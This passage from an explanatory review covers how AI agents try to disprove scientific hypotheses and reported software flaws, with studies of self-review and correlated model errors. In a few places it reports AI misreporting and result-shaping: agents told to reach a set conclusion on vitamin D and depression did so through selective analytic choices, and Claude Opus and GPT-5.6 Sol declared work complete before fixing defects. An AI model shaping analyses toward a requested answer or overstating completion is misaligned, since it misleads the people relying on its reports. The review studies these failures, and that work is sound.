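Huang and colleagues took several sensible precautions. The design agent doesn't see the full data, so it can't invent a test to fit a pattern it has already noticed. Removing the relevance checker quadrupled the false positive rate on interleukin-2, so the checker evidently stops many bad tests. Three of the researchers rated 90 test plans themselves and judged 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the checker. The team also found no sign of deliberate fishing for low p-values in 128 failed runs.

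One of POPPER's published false positives involved the gene RAB39A. The design agent planned to test whether genetic variants near the gene affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether those variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The variants do affect it, with a p-value of 0.0000000000003, but this has no bearing on interleukin-2. The result raised POPPER's combined evidence score to about a million. It would take 17 further tests with a p-value of 1 to bring the score back below the threshold of 10, but POPPER stops testing as soon as the score passes that threshold. The relevance checker had approved the plan but did not check the test that the execution agent ran.

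A run on the gene GRAP2 shows another weakness. All four of its tests used the same table of gene activity in different tissues, and three of them measured the correlation between GRAP2 and interleukin-2 in slightly different ways. The p-values were 0.031, 0.18, 0.028 and 0.056. All are well above the 0.0025 that a single test would need, but together they brought the total to 20.9. Even the test with a p-value of 0.18 raised the total by 17%.

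Multiplying e-values is valid only if each one would average at most 1 given the data already used. This condition can fail when tests reuse the same table, because a chance correlation that produces a low p-value in one test will also produce low p-values in similar tests. The effect on false positives is limited in these experiments because the conversion to e-values is so strict. Running exactly the same test five times on the same data would keep the false positive rate just below 10%, though a sixth run would raise it to about 12%.

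POPPER also needs correct p-values, and agents often get them wrong. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) gave models 425 questions from economics, biology and medicine, each with a dataset, and let them choose the statistical method. GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 58.3% of the harder questions, and did so with a reasonably accurate p-value on only 30.5% of them. In one case, it noticed that a few extreme values could distort the analysis but still used a method sensitive to them, and reported a relationship that a more suitable method did not find.

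Such errors matter more when a program multiplies the results. A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, but if an agent mistakenly reports it as 0.0001, the factor is 50 and the hypothesis passes immediately. Training on simulated data with known answers helped a little. Miao and colleagues' much smaller model, trained this way, raised the two figures to 65.8% and 33.0%.

### Aiming at the favoured hypothesis

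To try to disprove the claim that a gene regulates interleukin-2, a biologist has to find a result that the claim rules out. The biologist might predict in advance that switching the gene off in immune cells will change their interleukin-2 output by at least 20%. If a precise experiment shows a change of less than 5%, that version of the hypothesis is wrong. The statistical test would treat "the change is at least 20%" as the hypothesis to reject, so a low p-value would be evidence against the biologist's prediction.

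Switching off the gene also deals with the confounding, because the cells are immune cells both before and after, so a difference between tissues can't explain the result. The benchmark's answers come from experiments of this sort, in which researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn genes up or down in human immune cells. A weaker test, using existing data, is to check whether the gene and interleukin-2 still correlate within a single type of immune cell. If they don't, the mix of cells in each tissue probably produced the original correlation.

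In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried a procedure inspired by POPPER that does target the agent's preferred explanations. Their agents learn a theory that works perfectly at first, then explore a simulated world and have to explain why the whole system later keeps stalling. The procedure makes the agent maintain rival explanations, each with predicted outcomes, and screens the next test by which explanations it could refute.

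The procedure made agents experiment more. They only took readings, and changed nothing in the world, in 5 of 39 runs with it, compared with 18 of 39 without it. But they made an average of only 0.26 more of the 18 possible findings (95% interval −0.03 to 0.56). Having agents periodically rewrite their notes to include their best explanation and any remaining puzzles raised the average by 0.23, with about a twentieth as many extra model calls. Better tests are of limited use to an agent that can't think of the right explanation to test. Agents without any added procedure often abandoned the theory's central assumption, but none of the 11 models worked out the hidden cause unless the researchers described it.

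### One survey, two conclusions

Even with a suitable test, an analyst has to decide whom to include, what to adjust for and how to measure the outcome. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, showed how much these decisions can affect the result. They gave two agents the same data from a US health survey of 2017–2018, which included blood levels of vitamin D and a 27-point questionnaire on symptoms of depression. They told one agent to produce an analysis in which people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms, and the other to find no association. The agents were not allowed to invent data and had to make choices that a researcher could defend.

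| | Told to find an association | Told to find none |
|---|---|---|
| Survey weights, which make the sample representative | Required | Left out of the main analysis |
| Adjustments | Age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, weight and smoking | Age and sex, with ethnicity optional |
| Participants | Adults with the necessary data | Could be restricted, for example to people with higher incomes |
| Change in symptoms per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | −0.045 points | +0.005 points |
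| 95% interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| p-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |

Each agent produced the result it was told to produce. In POPPER, the first p-value would give an e-value of 20.4 and the hypothesis would pass, while the second would give 0.54. POPPER's design agent chooses a test before seeing the data, but its execution agent makes many of these smaller decisions while looking at the data.

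The two agents' estimates conflict less than their conclusions do. The first agent's −0.045 lies just inside the lower end of the second agent's interval, which is more than twice as wide as the first agent's. The second analysis therefore couldn't detect an association this small, but it doesn't show that there is none. The first agent's estimate amounts to less than a quarter of a point on the questionnaire for a difference of 50 nmol/L. The experiment shows what agents can produce on request, but it didn't measure how often agents with neutral instructions go wrong.

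Fa and Culjak argue that this is a growing problem because agents have made plausible analyses so easy to produce. A broken program will fail when somebody runs it, but a wrong conclusion from survey data can go undetected no matter how many times the same survey is reanalyzed. They say journals should treat agents' results in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until experiments confirm them.

One proposal for observational research is that every claim should come with evidence of a serious attempt to disprove it. An agent would suggest alternative explanations and run checks that should make the result disappear if it came from confounding, biased selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of method. Authors would submit a runnable version of their analysis, and reviewers would have agents try to disprove its main claim. Researchers used to have the excuse that such checks took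 too much time, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can test one just as easily.

One paper cites POPPER as proof that agents can do this kind of work, but objects that it only reanalyses existing databases and can't run the experiments that would separate rival explanations. For instance, a randomized trial of vitamin D supplements could test whether vitamin D prevents symptoms of depression or whether people with depression spend less time in the sun.

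The proposal doesn't specify what counts as a serious attempt or a successful one, and Fa and Culjak haven't tested it. Without such criteria, a reviewer's agent told to break the vitamin D claim could drop the survey weights, narrow the sample and report that the association had vanished, as their own second agent did. To refute the claim, the agent would need an analysis precise enough to detect an effect of −0.045 points and an interval that excludes that effect.

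## Trying to disprove reported software flaws

People who maintain software receive large numbers of plausible reports of security flaws, and they have to read every one because any of them might be real. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how the project behind curl, a data-transfer tool, permanently ended its rewards for reported flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such reward schemes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty because reviewers could not keep up with the volume.

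If 5% of reports are real, a maintainer has to read 20 on average to find one real flaw. A disproof step that wrongly rejected only a tenth of the real reports would still have to reject about 95% of the false ones for half of the remaining reports to be real.

Many false reports contain a mistake that someone can check. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a short program that stores two pieces of text under different labels, one from the user and one that is fixed and harmless. The program then retrieves the harmless text and uses it in a system command. Two popular code scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, warned that the user's text might reach the command, because they did not track which text belonged to which label. Anyone who reads the line that retrieves the text can refute the warning. Dragos' *Refuted by Default*, an account of how a security company checks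 its own software, describes other common mistakes. The AI may miss a defence elsewhere in the program, flag code that never runs, or assume that the attacker is already an administrator.

### Tools that argue against their own findings

Several companies now have AI agents try to disprove a finding before an engineer sees it. At Dragos, a finding must survive three separate attempts to reject it. Cloudflare describes an audit in which "hunter" agents look for flaws and other agents then try to disprove each one.

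Anthropic sells a code scanner with a similar step. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, Claude re-examines each finding "to prove or disprove it", filters out false alarms, and rates the rest for severity and confidence. The confidence rating lets the tool report a doubtful finding without presenting it as certain. Anthropic also says its researchers found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. That number isn't enough to judge how well the re-examination works, because Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms got through or how many real flaws Claude dismissed.

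Capital One, an American bank, released its scanner VulnHunter as open source on 16 July 2026. VulnHunter starts where outsiders can send data to a program, such as a file upload, and follows that data through the code. Capital One's *Announcing VulnHunter* describes a "falsification engine" that then looks for false assumptions, gaps in the argument and conditions that would stop the attack.

*Capital One's Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings*, a software developer's reading of the public instructions for this step, reports that the verifier lists every candidate and must return a verdict on each, with any omission counted as a failure. The verifier searches the whole codebase for defences that the original agents may have missed, and must cite a file and line to dismiss a finding as false. If a finding survives, VulnHunter tries to reproduce the flaw and proposes a fix.

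Both requirements make it harder for the verifier to take shortcuts. If it could leave candidates out, a real flaw might be lost between stages without ever being rejected. If it didn't have to cite code, it could dismiss a finding by saying that the framework probably handles the problem. Similarly, Oh and colleagues' agents had to give evidence for a verdict on every suspicion they had written down.

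The rule about evidence also determines what happens in doubtful cases. Suppose a finding is real only if a separate login service fails to check passwords properly, and the verifier can't see that service's code. The verifier should keep the finding because it has no line to cite against it. But Capital One's announcement describes a tool that immediately discards findings based on unsupported assumptions, which would seem to include this one. Discarding such findings saves developers time but may hide real flaws.

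The verifier's instructions also include the claim that about 50% of candidates have historically been false. Capital One has published no sample, measurement method or benchmark to support that figure. A model given this figure may reject about half of the candidates even in a project where nearly all of them are false. Capital One reports that it used VulnHunter on thousands of its own repositories, but wide use doesn't show that the tool is accurate.

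### Advocates, opponents and a compulsory test

Agarwal describes one such procedure in much more detail, including its mistakes. Over 31 days, Agarwal used AI agents to search for defects in seven targets, among them encryption libraries, compilers and the official standard for the C++ programming language. The final version of the procedure for security flaws has five stages.

1. **Search.** At least three agents search different parts of the code, each with different background material, such as past flaws or a list of the most frequently edited files. For every candidate, the agent has to explain why the flaw might not be exploitable.
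2. **First review.** One advocate argues that the flaw is real, while two opponents argue that it isn't. The opponents see only the claim and not the advocate's reasoning. The candidate survives if neither opponent can refute it by pointing to the code and the advocate makes a plausible case.
3. **Second review.** Two advocates face three opponents. One opponent gets a full summary of the work so far, another gets only the claim, and the third, a stronger model, gets a partial summary.
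4. **Test.** Agents run the software to find out whether the flaw actually occurs. Other agents challenge its severity rating, which they lowered in eight of nine cases.
5. **Outside critic.** A model from a different family receives a short summary and looks for mistakes that related models might share.

A person reviews whatever is left before reporting it. Agarwal hides the advocate's reasoning because a reader who starts from a persuasive argument may accept its assumptions, and cites a controlled study in which reviewers with a fresh context did better. The advocates are there to stop the opponents from rejecting real flaws too easily.

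### What a 79% rejection rate means

The agents rejected about 135 of about 171 candidate security flaws (79%). Two of the later campaigns used the settled version of the procedure, and in those the agents rejected 25 of 30 (83%).

These percentages are not catch rates, because nobody knows how many of the candidates were real. The agents rejected 135 candidates and kept 36. If only those 36 were real, the agents made no mistakes. If 72 were real, the agents could have rejected 36 real flaws along with the 99 false ones.

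The rejection rate also depends heavily on what kind of flaw the search finds. In the C++ standard, where there is no program to run and a committee decides what counts as a defect, about 20 of 23 candidates survived attempts to disprove them. Nineteen of every 20 confirmed defects were editorial, and these are presumably easier to recognize than security flaws.

Acceptance by outsiders is better evidence. Four of the security findings received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for software flaws, and maintainers merged eight other security-related fixes, though the status of two of those is disputed. That makes 12 accepted findings, about a third of the 36 that survived. The others may also be real, since some reports were still under review, but the paper doesn't show how many are.

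Each stage's contribution is also unclear. According to the paper, the first review rejected about 63% of the candidates and the second about 42% of those that remained. At those rates, the two reviews would account for about 135 rejections, leaving almost none for the test and the outside critic, yet Agarwal credits the critic alone with about five. The figures come from one person, who assigned the rejections to stages afterwards and combined several rounds of searching.

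The critic's work is easier to assess on libfuse, a library for building file systems. There, the critic found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the other agents had approved. It also found 3 bugs that they had missed.

### Ten reviewers and one test

The compulsory test came from a mistake in Agarwal's first campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten of the more than 80 agents examined a suspected "padding oracle", a flaw in which a program's responses reveal something about encrypted messages. All ten, including a stronger model that acted as arbiter, judged it to be real. A separate instance with a fresh context then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Two of them would have produced different responses if the flaw had been real, but the responses were identical.

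The reviewers all wrongly assumed that if a decrypted message had valid padding (the filler that brings it up to a standard length), OpenSSL must have recovered the real key. This is true of the original message, but not of the altered messages that the supposed attack depended on. Those produce a wrong key whether or not the padding looks valid, so OpenSSL rejects them all in the same way.

More reviewers probably wouldn't have helped if they shared the assumption, and voting has the same weakness. The instance that ran the test hadn't read the earlier discussion, so a fresh reviewer might have caught the mistake without running anything. But the test didn't require anyone to notice the faulty assumption, because even an agent that believed the flaw was real would have seen two identical responses.

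In another campaign, on the encryption library wolfSSL, three agents read the same specification and made the same mistake about byte order. A stronger model with a fresh context corrected them by reasoning alone, so it is possible to break a false consensus without running a program.

Tests can also be wrong. Another supposed flaw in wolfSSL passed its test because the test program had detected its own calculation instead of a leak from the library. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour, not something the test itself produced. POPPER's execution agent also measured the wrong thing in its test of RAB39A.

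*OpenAnt* (2026), an open-source scanner, automates this kind of test. It builds a temporary environment for each finding, runs the test in a sealed container and then deletes the environment. Its developers report that it found previously unknown flaws in widely used projects and produced substantially fewer false alarms.

### The flaw that everyone rejected

Agarwal's agents also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library. They accepted that a calculation could go wrong, but concluded that this would take an input of at least 174 megabytes, which nobody could plausibly deliver. After Agarwal overrode them, another agent with a different task searched for a smaller input and found one of 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw later received a CVE number.

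The objection that defeated this finding was that *no* input below 174 megabytes would work, so one small working example refuted it. Nobody had tried as hard to disprove the objection as the opponents had tried to disprove the candidate. In Shao and colleagues' proof checker, a second model examines the alleged faults, and VulnHunter's verifier at least has to support a dismissal with a line of code. That requirement might not have been enough here, since the line the agents had in mind may well have existed even though their conclusion about the smallest input was wrong.

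The design makes such mistakes fairly likely. Suppose each opponent wrongly refutes a real flaw 10% of the time, the opponents make independent mistakes, and one refutation in either review is enough to reject a candidate. The five opponents across both reviews would then reject 41% of real flaws. The figure would be lower if opponents tended to make the same mistakes, and the orchestrating agent may overrule a weak objection, but every extra opponent adds to the risk. Moshkov and colleagues could tolerate rejecting four out of five correct proofs because the system kept working on them. A rejected software flaw, however, stays in the program and goes unreported unless somebody reopens the case.

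Agarwal didn't measure recall, the share of all real flaws that the procedure finds and keeps. As one remedy, the paper suggests an agent that automatically tries to rescue a unanimously rejected candidate without seeing the earlier discussion. Agarwal hasn't tested this. For now, a person decides whether to overrule a rejection.

Other limits make the paper a useful case history rather than an experiment. One operator with expertise in the field ran everything, and no one has repeated the work. Agarwal never removed parts of the procedure one at a time to see what difference each made. The procedure also changed during the project, with 56 rules written in response to mistakes on OpenSSL. About 15 agents found two CVE-numbered flaws in libfuse, while the first 80 or so on OpenSSL found none, but libfuse may have been an easier target. The project cost about $250 in subscription fees, or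 $62 for each of the four CVE numbers, not counting Agarwal's time.

### Comparing agents with a single reading

Xiong and Zhang ran a more controlled comparison using alerts from conventional scanners, which match code against known patterns. They gave each alert to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat. In one version, the model saw the alert and the complete flagged file and gave a verdict in a single reply. In the others, it worked through one of three agent programs (Aider, OpenHands or SWE-agent) and could explore the code over several steps.

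They began with a standard set of small Java programs, 1,325 of which were harmless. At least one of four scanners had flagged 98.3% of these. A single reading by Claude reduced the figure to 23.0%, and Claude with SWE-agent reduced it to 6.3%. For GPT-5, the agent lowered the figure from 20.4% to 14.1%. DeepSeek did slightly better without an agent (11.2%) than with one (13.1%). But these numbers cover only harmless programs, so a filter that dismissed every alert would score a perfect 0%.

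A second test, on real Java projects, also counted the real flaws that the models dismissed. It used 50 alerts, 31 false and 19 real. The table gives the results for OpenHands and for a single reading. The false rejection rates and the factors are calculated from the published percentages. As before, the factor is how much the odds that an alert is real are multiplied when it survives.

| | False alerts dismissed (catch rate) | Real flaws dismissed (false rejection rate) | Factor |
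|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single reading | 61.3% | 26.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 67.7% | 10.5% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat, single reading | 67.7% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 38.7% | 0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, single reading | 85.7% | 57.1% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 93.3% | 66.7% | 5.0 |

GPT-5 achieved the 93.3% in the last row, which the paper's summary highlights, but it also dismissed two out of three real flaws. Three quarters of the alerts it kept were real, which might suit a volunteer who has time for only a few reports. A bank would probably prefer DeepSeek with OpenHands, which kept every real flaw, although half of the alerts it kept were false.

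OpenHands raised the factor for all three models, but in different ways. Claude improved on both measures, DeepSeek became much less likely to dismiss alerts, and GPT-5 became even more likely to dismiss them. The sample is small, so each real flaw counts for about five percentage points. One researcher labelled nearly all the alerts alone, and the GPT-5 rows don't cover all 50 alerts.

The clearest advantage for an agent came from a third test, on 50 alerts in C and C++ projects. The flaws were fixed 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's known training cutoff, so the model couldn't have memorized them. Two people labelled the alerts separately, agreed on 43 and settled the rest by discussion. Claude with SWE-agent dismissed 21 of the 22 false alerts and 1 of the 28 real flaws. Without the agent, in a single reading, Claude dismissed only 8 of the false alerts.

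Xiong and Zhang attribute the improvement mainly to the agent moving between files and working over several steps, rather than to having more code in the initial prompt. Whether a warning in one file is correct often depends on a check in another, and an agent that finds a call to that check can read the check's code.

Some warnings are harder to settle this way. On the small Java programs, using OpenHands lowered Claude's success rate at dismissing false alerts about weak cryptography from 55.2% to 29.2%. Following the data through the program may not settle these alerts, because whether an encryption method is acceptable can depend on a policy.

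The instructions told the agents to decide whether each alert was a real flaw or a false alarm, but didn't tell them to try to disprove it. The experiment therefore supports letting a reviewer look things up, but it doesn't test whether a reviewer told to refute the alert would do better. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, where both kinds of verifier could look things up, the direction of the question mattered only when the model wrote its points down first.

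### When new evidence overturns earlier conclusions

A report of a flaw usually makes one claim, but a long investigation produces many claims that depend on earlier ones, so refuting an early claim can undermine the rest. In July 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published a benchmark based on a long investigation of fast16. This program from 2005 sabotages engineering simulations by altering the software that runs them.

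Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, which republishes SentinelLABS' account, explains why the program is a good test. Five earlier models tried to analyse it on their own, and at best they concluded that it was a rootkit, a program that hides deep in an operating system. Most human experts also thought so at first.

The benchmark has eight stages. The model starts with fast16 alone and has to annotate its code in enough detail for others to check every claim. It then receives a copy of LS-DYNA, the simulation software that fast16 targets, and after that other versions of LS-DYNA and two packages that are not targets. In later stages it receives parts of another possible target and public reports by other researchers, and has to write a report fit to publish. In the last stage it receives new evidence about the other possible target, which it has already assessed. At each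 stage it has to drop conclusions that the evidence contradicts and keep those that still hold.

In the July results, only GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, completed all eight stages. It did so in all three of its runs, which used different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5.5 never got past the first stage, although some of its runs lasted a day or two. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further, but tended to declare work ready before they had fixed visible defects. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 had only one run, with a budget of $100.

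In one run, Sol mistakenly suggested that fast16 might be a general tool for making old software compatible, not a weapon. The program contains 101 rules for recognizing and changing other software's code, and Sol had found that some of them also matched the two packages that were not targets. The matches were real, but they were also consistent with a weapon, because loosely written rules will match some unrelated code by accident.

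Sol then looked for a prediction on which the two explanations differed. If fast16 were a compatibility tool, its changes to the other packages should also make sense as a sequence. The matches produced a meaningful series of changes in LS-DYNA, but only scattered fragments in the other two packages. Sol kept the measurements but withdrew its hypothesis and marked it as rejected, so that later stages would not build on it.

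Weaker models could do parts of this too. The Opus models, for example, tested a speculative connection and rejected it when it failed the test. According to SentinelLABS, the completed runs differed in what the model did after a claim was refuted. It traced every conclusion and file that depended on the claim, fixed the cause of the error, carried the correction through, and ran a check that could have disproved the corrected version. If a model only rewrites the sentence containing the mistake, the rest of the investigation still depends on it.

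The benchmark covers only one investigation, and it can't separate Sol's ability from the help it received. SentinelLABS' staff chose when to release new evidence, pointed out what Sol was overlooking and decided what counted as good enough. Sol repeatedly declared work complete before a later review found serious problems.

SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), the announcement for a September webinar, reports that two of the six model families SentinelOne had tested completed the benchmark, and that both made real errors. In one case, a set of automated checks reported "no failures" for a wrong conclusion.

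## Review by a fresh session or a different model

A model that reviews its own answer can miss a mistake for two reasons. Its earlier reasoning in the conversation may lead it to repeat a wrong assumption, or it may have a weakness that every copy of the model shares. Suppose the agent that split the dinner bill now reviews its payment requests. It has already treated the invitation as a list of the people who came, and is likely to do so again. A fresh session, meaning a new instance of the model that sees the payment requests but not the conversation, doesn't have that history. But if the model generally treats invitations as attendance lists, the new instance will make the same mistake, while a different model might not.

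### Anchoring and shared weaknesses

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) measured anchoring by putting the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen open models without a thinking mode reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the mistake was in their own reply. They could evidently correct many of these mistakes, because adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed most of the gap. Reasoning models had little or no gap even without it.

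However, anchoring may explain only a small share of real mistakes. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, whether the mistakes were presented as their own or the user's.

A new conversation helps in some tasks. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how well models could tell their working code from their broken code, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models scored 0.99 in a new conversation and 0.89 to 0.92 in the conversation where they had written the code.

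Hiding who wrote the answer also seems sensible. All ten models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. But *Verification Mirage* (2026) shows that a fresh session with no labels still isn't enough. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, and all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors, after adjusting for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing. At those odds, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

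*QED* (2026) reports the same problem with a system that writes mathematical proofs. Even when separate calls to one model wrote and checked the proofs, the checker often missed subtle flaws.

### An advantage that disappeared

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. For example, it made a program that counts business days treat Saturday as a working day. The same model reviewed each item three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

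A program compared the reviewers' findings with the 150 planted errors and calculated an F1 score for each review. F1 combines precision, the share of findings that are right, with recall, the share of planted errors that the reviewer found:

F1 = 2 × correct findings / (all findings + planted errors)

An average fresh-session review reported 4.5 findings, of which 1.4 were right. Its F1 score is twice the number of right findings divided by the sum of all findings and planted errors. With five planted errors, that is 2.8/9.5, or about 29%. Each false alarm increases the denominator, so a reviewer can't raise the score much by reporting everything that looks suspicious. The program counted findings as false even when they described real errors that nobody had planted. Since every item contained errors, the experiment can't show how often a reviewer would object to sound work.

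| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | F1, run 1 | F1, run 2 | F1, run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, sees only the item | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, also sees the original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that review in a fresh session beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.008). That test used only run 1, where the gap was 11.5 points. The paper also wrongly stated that the ranking held in all three runs.

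Song found the problem when reusing the data for a later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), and corrected the original. The new analysis averages each item's scores over all available runs before comparing the conditions. It also leaves out the third run of same-session reviews, because 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been the model's unedited output. The fresh session's lead shrank to 1.5 percentage points (28.6% against 27.1%, p = 0.26).

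Both changes matter. If the suspicious run were included, the same-session average would be 24.5% and the difference would still be significant. The corrected result doesn't prove that the two kinds of review are equally good, because 30 items are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

The comparison was also confounded, because the same-session reviewer saw the original request and the fresh reviewer didn't. Many fresh-session reviews were in English, while the items and the descriptions of the planted errors were in Korean, so the matching program may have missed some valid findings. The reviewers in the second row of the table also started afresh, but they scored lower than a single review in the original conversation. That doesn't fit the theory well, though nobody tested the difference.

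A review in a fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), and this result held up. So it is probably better to start a new conversation for a second review.

### Adding a different model

The later paper added 540 reviews by three models from other companies. The table compares fresh-session reviews in which every model received the same instructions and saw only the item.

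| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 on programs | F1 on tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 23.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the items | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% | 40.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% | – | – |

No other model's F1 differed significantly from Opus's. Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, had no advantage over having Opus review its own work.

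Adding a second model's findings to Opus's did help. One Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Opus reviews found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). In the mixed pair, Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common.

However, GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as the two Opus reviews together, so the mixed pair may have done well because GPT-5.4 was better at reviewing these items, rather than because it was a different model. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, not a significant difference. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%. On an older public set of model errors, Song also found no clear difference between a mixed pair and two reviews by one model.

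Opus reviewed its own programs better than other models did, but on the tutorials every review by another model scored higher than every kind of review by Opus. Nobody has tested why, and the pattern could change in a larger experiment, since this one had only ten programs and ten tutorials.

A different model also has its own knowledge gaps. By a rough keyword count, such gaps caused 9.4% of the other models' false alarms, mostly claims that a tool or feature didn't exist when it did. If a falsification pass lets such an objection block an answer, the system will reject a correct answer because of a gap in the reviewer's knowledge.

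### Why a second round invents faults

A single review can miss nearly half of the errors or more. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether a second round would find more of them, using the same 30 items. After the first review, the reviewer wrote questions and a separate session answered them as the author. A new reviewer session then saw the item with the questions and answers, and looked for further errors.

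The second round raised the number of planted errors found per item from 2.64 to 3.03, but raised the number of false findings from 5.23 to 8.47, or 62%. F1 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%. (These scores are higher than in the earlier experiment because Song had revised the matching program.)

Song attributes the extra false findings to pressure to find something. The first review picks up the easy errors. A model that is then asked for new ones, whether or not any remain, has to report weaker and weaker suspicions to comply. For one program, the first round found three planted errors. The second produced seven more findings, of which one was right. The other six included vague worries about performance, style suggestions and unlikely special cases. The instructions for the second same-session review in the earlier experiment probably had a similar effect, because they told the model that something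 might have been missed and asked it to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before.

The experiment doesn't isolate this pressure, though. In another condition, the second reviewer was a fresh session that had no information about the first round. It added 4.47 false findings per item, more than the 3.24 added by the reviewer with the questions and answers. A reviewer that isn't told the easy errors are gone has no reason to look beyond them. Much of the increase may therefore come from adding together the false alarms of two reviews. Pressure could still affect each review, since the instructions ask for errors every time.

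*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix as well as judge the code. Requiring a fix pushes the model toward finding a fault. To correct for this, the paper treats the proposed fix as evidence and checks it against the original program.

Another remedy is to let one step suggest errors freely and have a separate step decide whether each one is real. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on judging both whole mathematical solutions and single alleged errors in them. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on specific errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Shao and colleagues' second check on proof critiques works for the same reason. With a second step, the reviewer can safely raise weak suspicions, provided that this step doesn't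 repeat the misunderstanding behind them.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because question writers include tempting wrong answers.

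When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' statistical model predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the second leaderboard, where accuracy mattered less, sharing a company and sharing a basic design each added 7 or 8 points.

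*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in much newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each correctly picked the better of two replies in 91% to 93% of 400 cases. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means their mistakes were unrelated and 1 means they always failed on the same cases. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six leading models in the study, pairs from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

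Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. If the first is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%.

| If the second judge's errors are | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Factor by which agreement multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first's | 92% | 8% | 11.5 |
| Correlated at 0.56 | 40% | 3.5% | 1.6 |

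Agreement between the two judges would raise the chance of a right answer from 92% to about 95%, compared with more than 99% if their errors were independent.

Errors in the answer key may inflate these correlations, because two accurate models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. This matters most for the best models, which make few real mistakes. Hossain and colleagues showed that deliberately corrupting some labels hardly changed their results, but they used weaker models that made many more errors.

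Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. A surprising event will make most forecasters wrong in the same direction, but this affects people as well as models.

### Choosing a reviewer that errs differently

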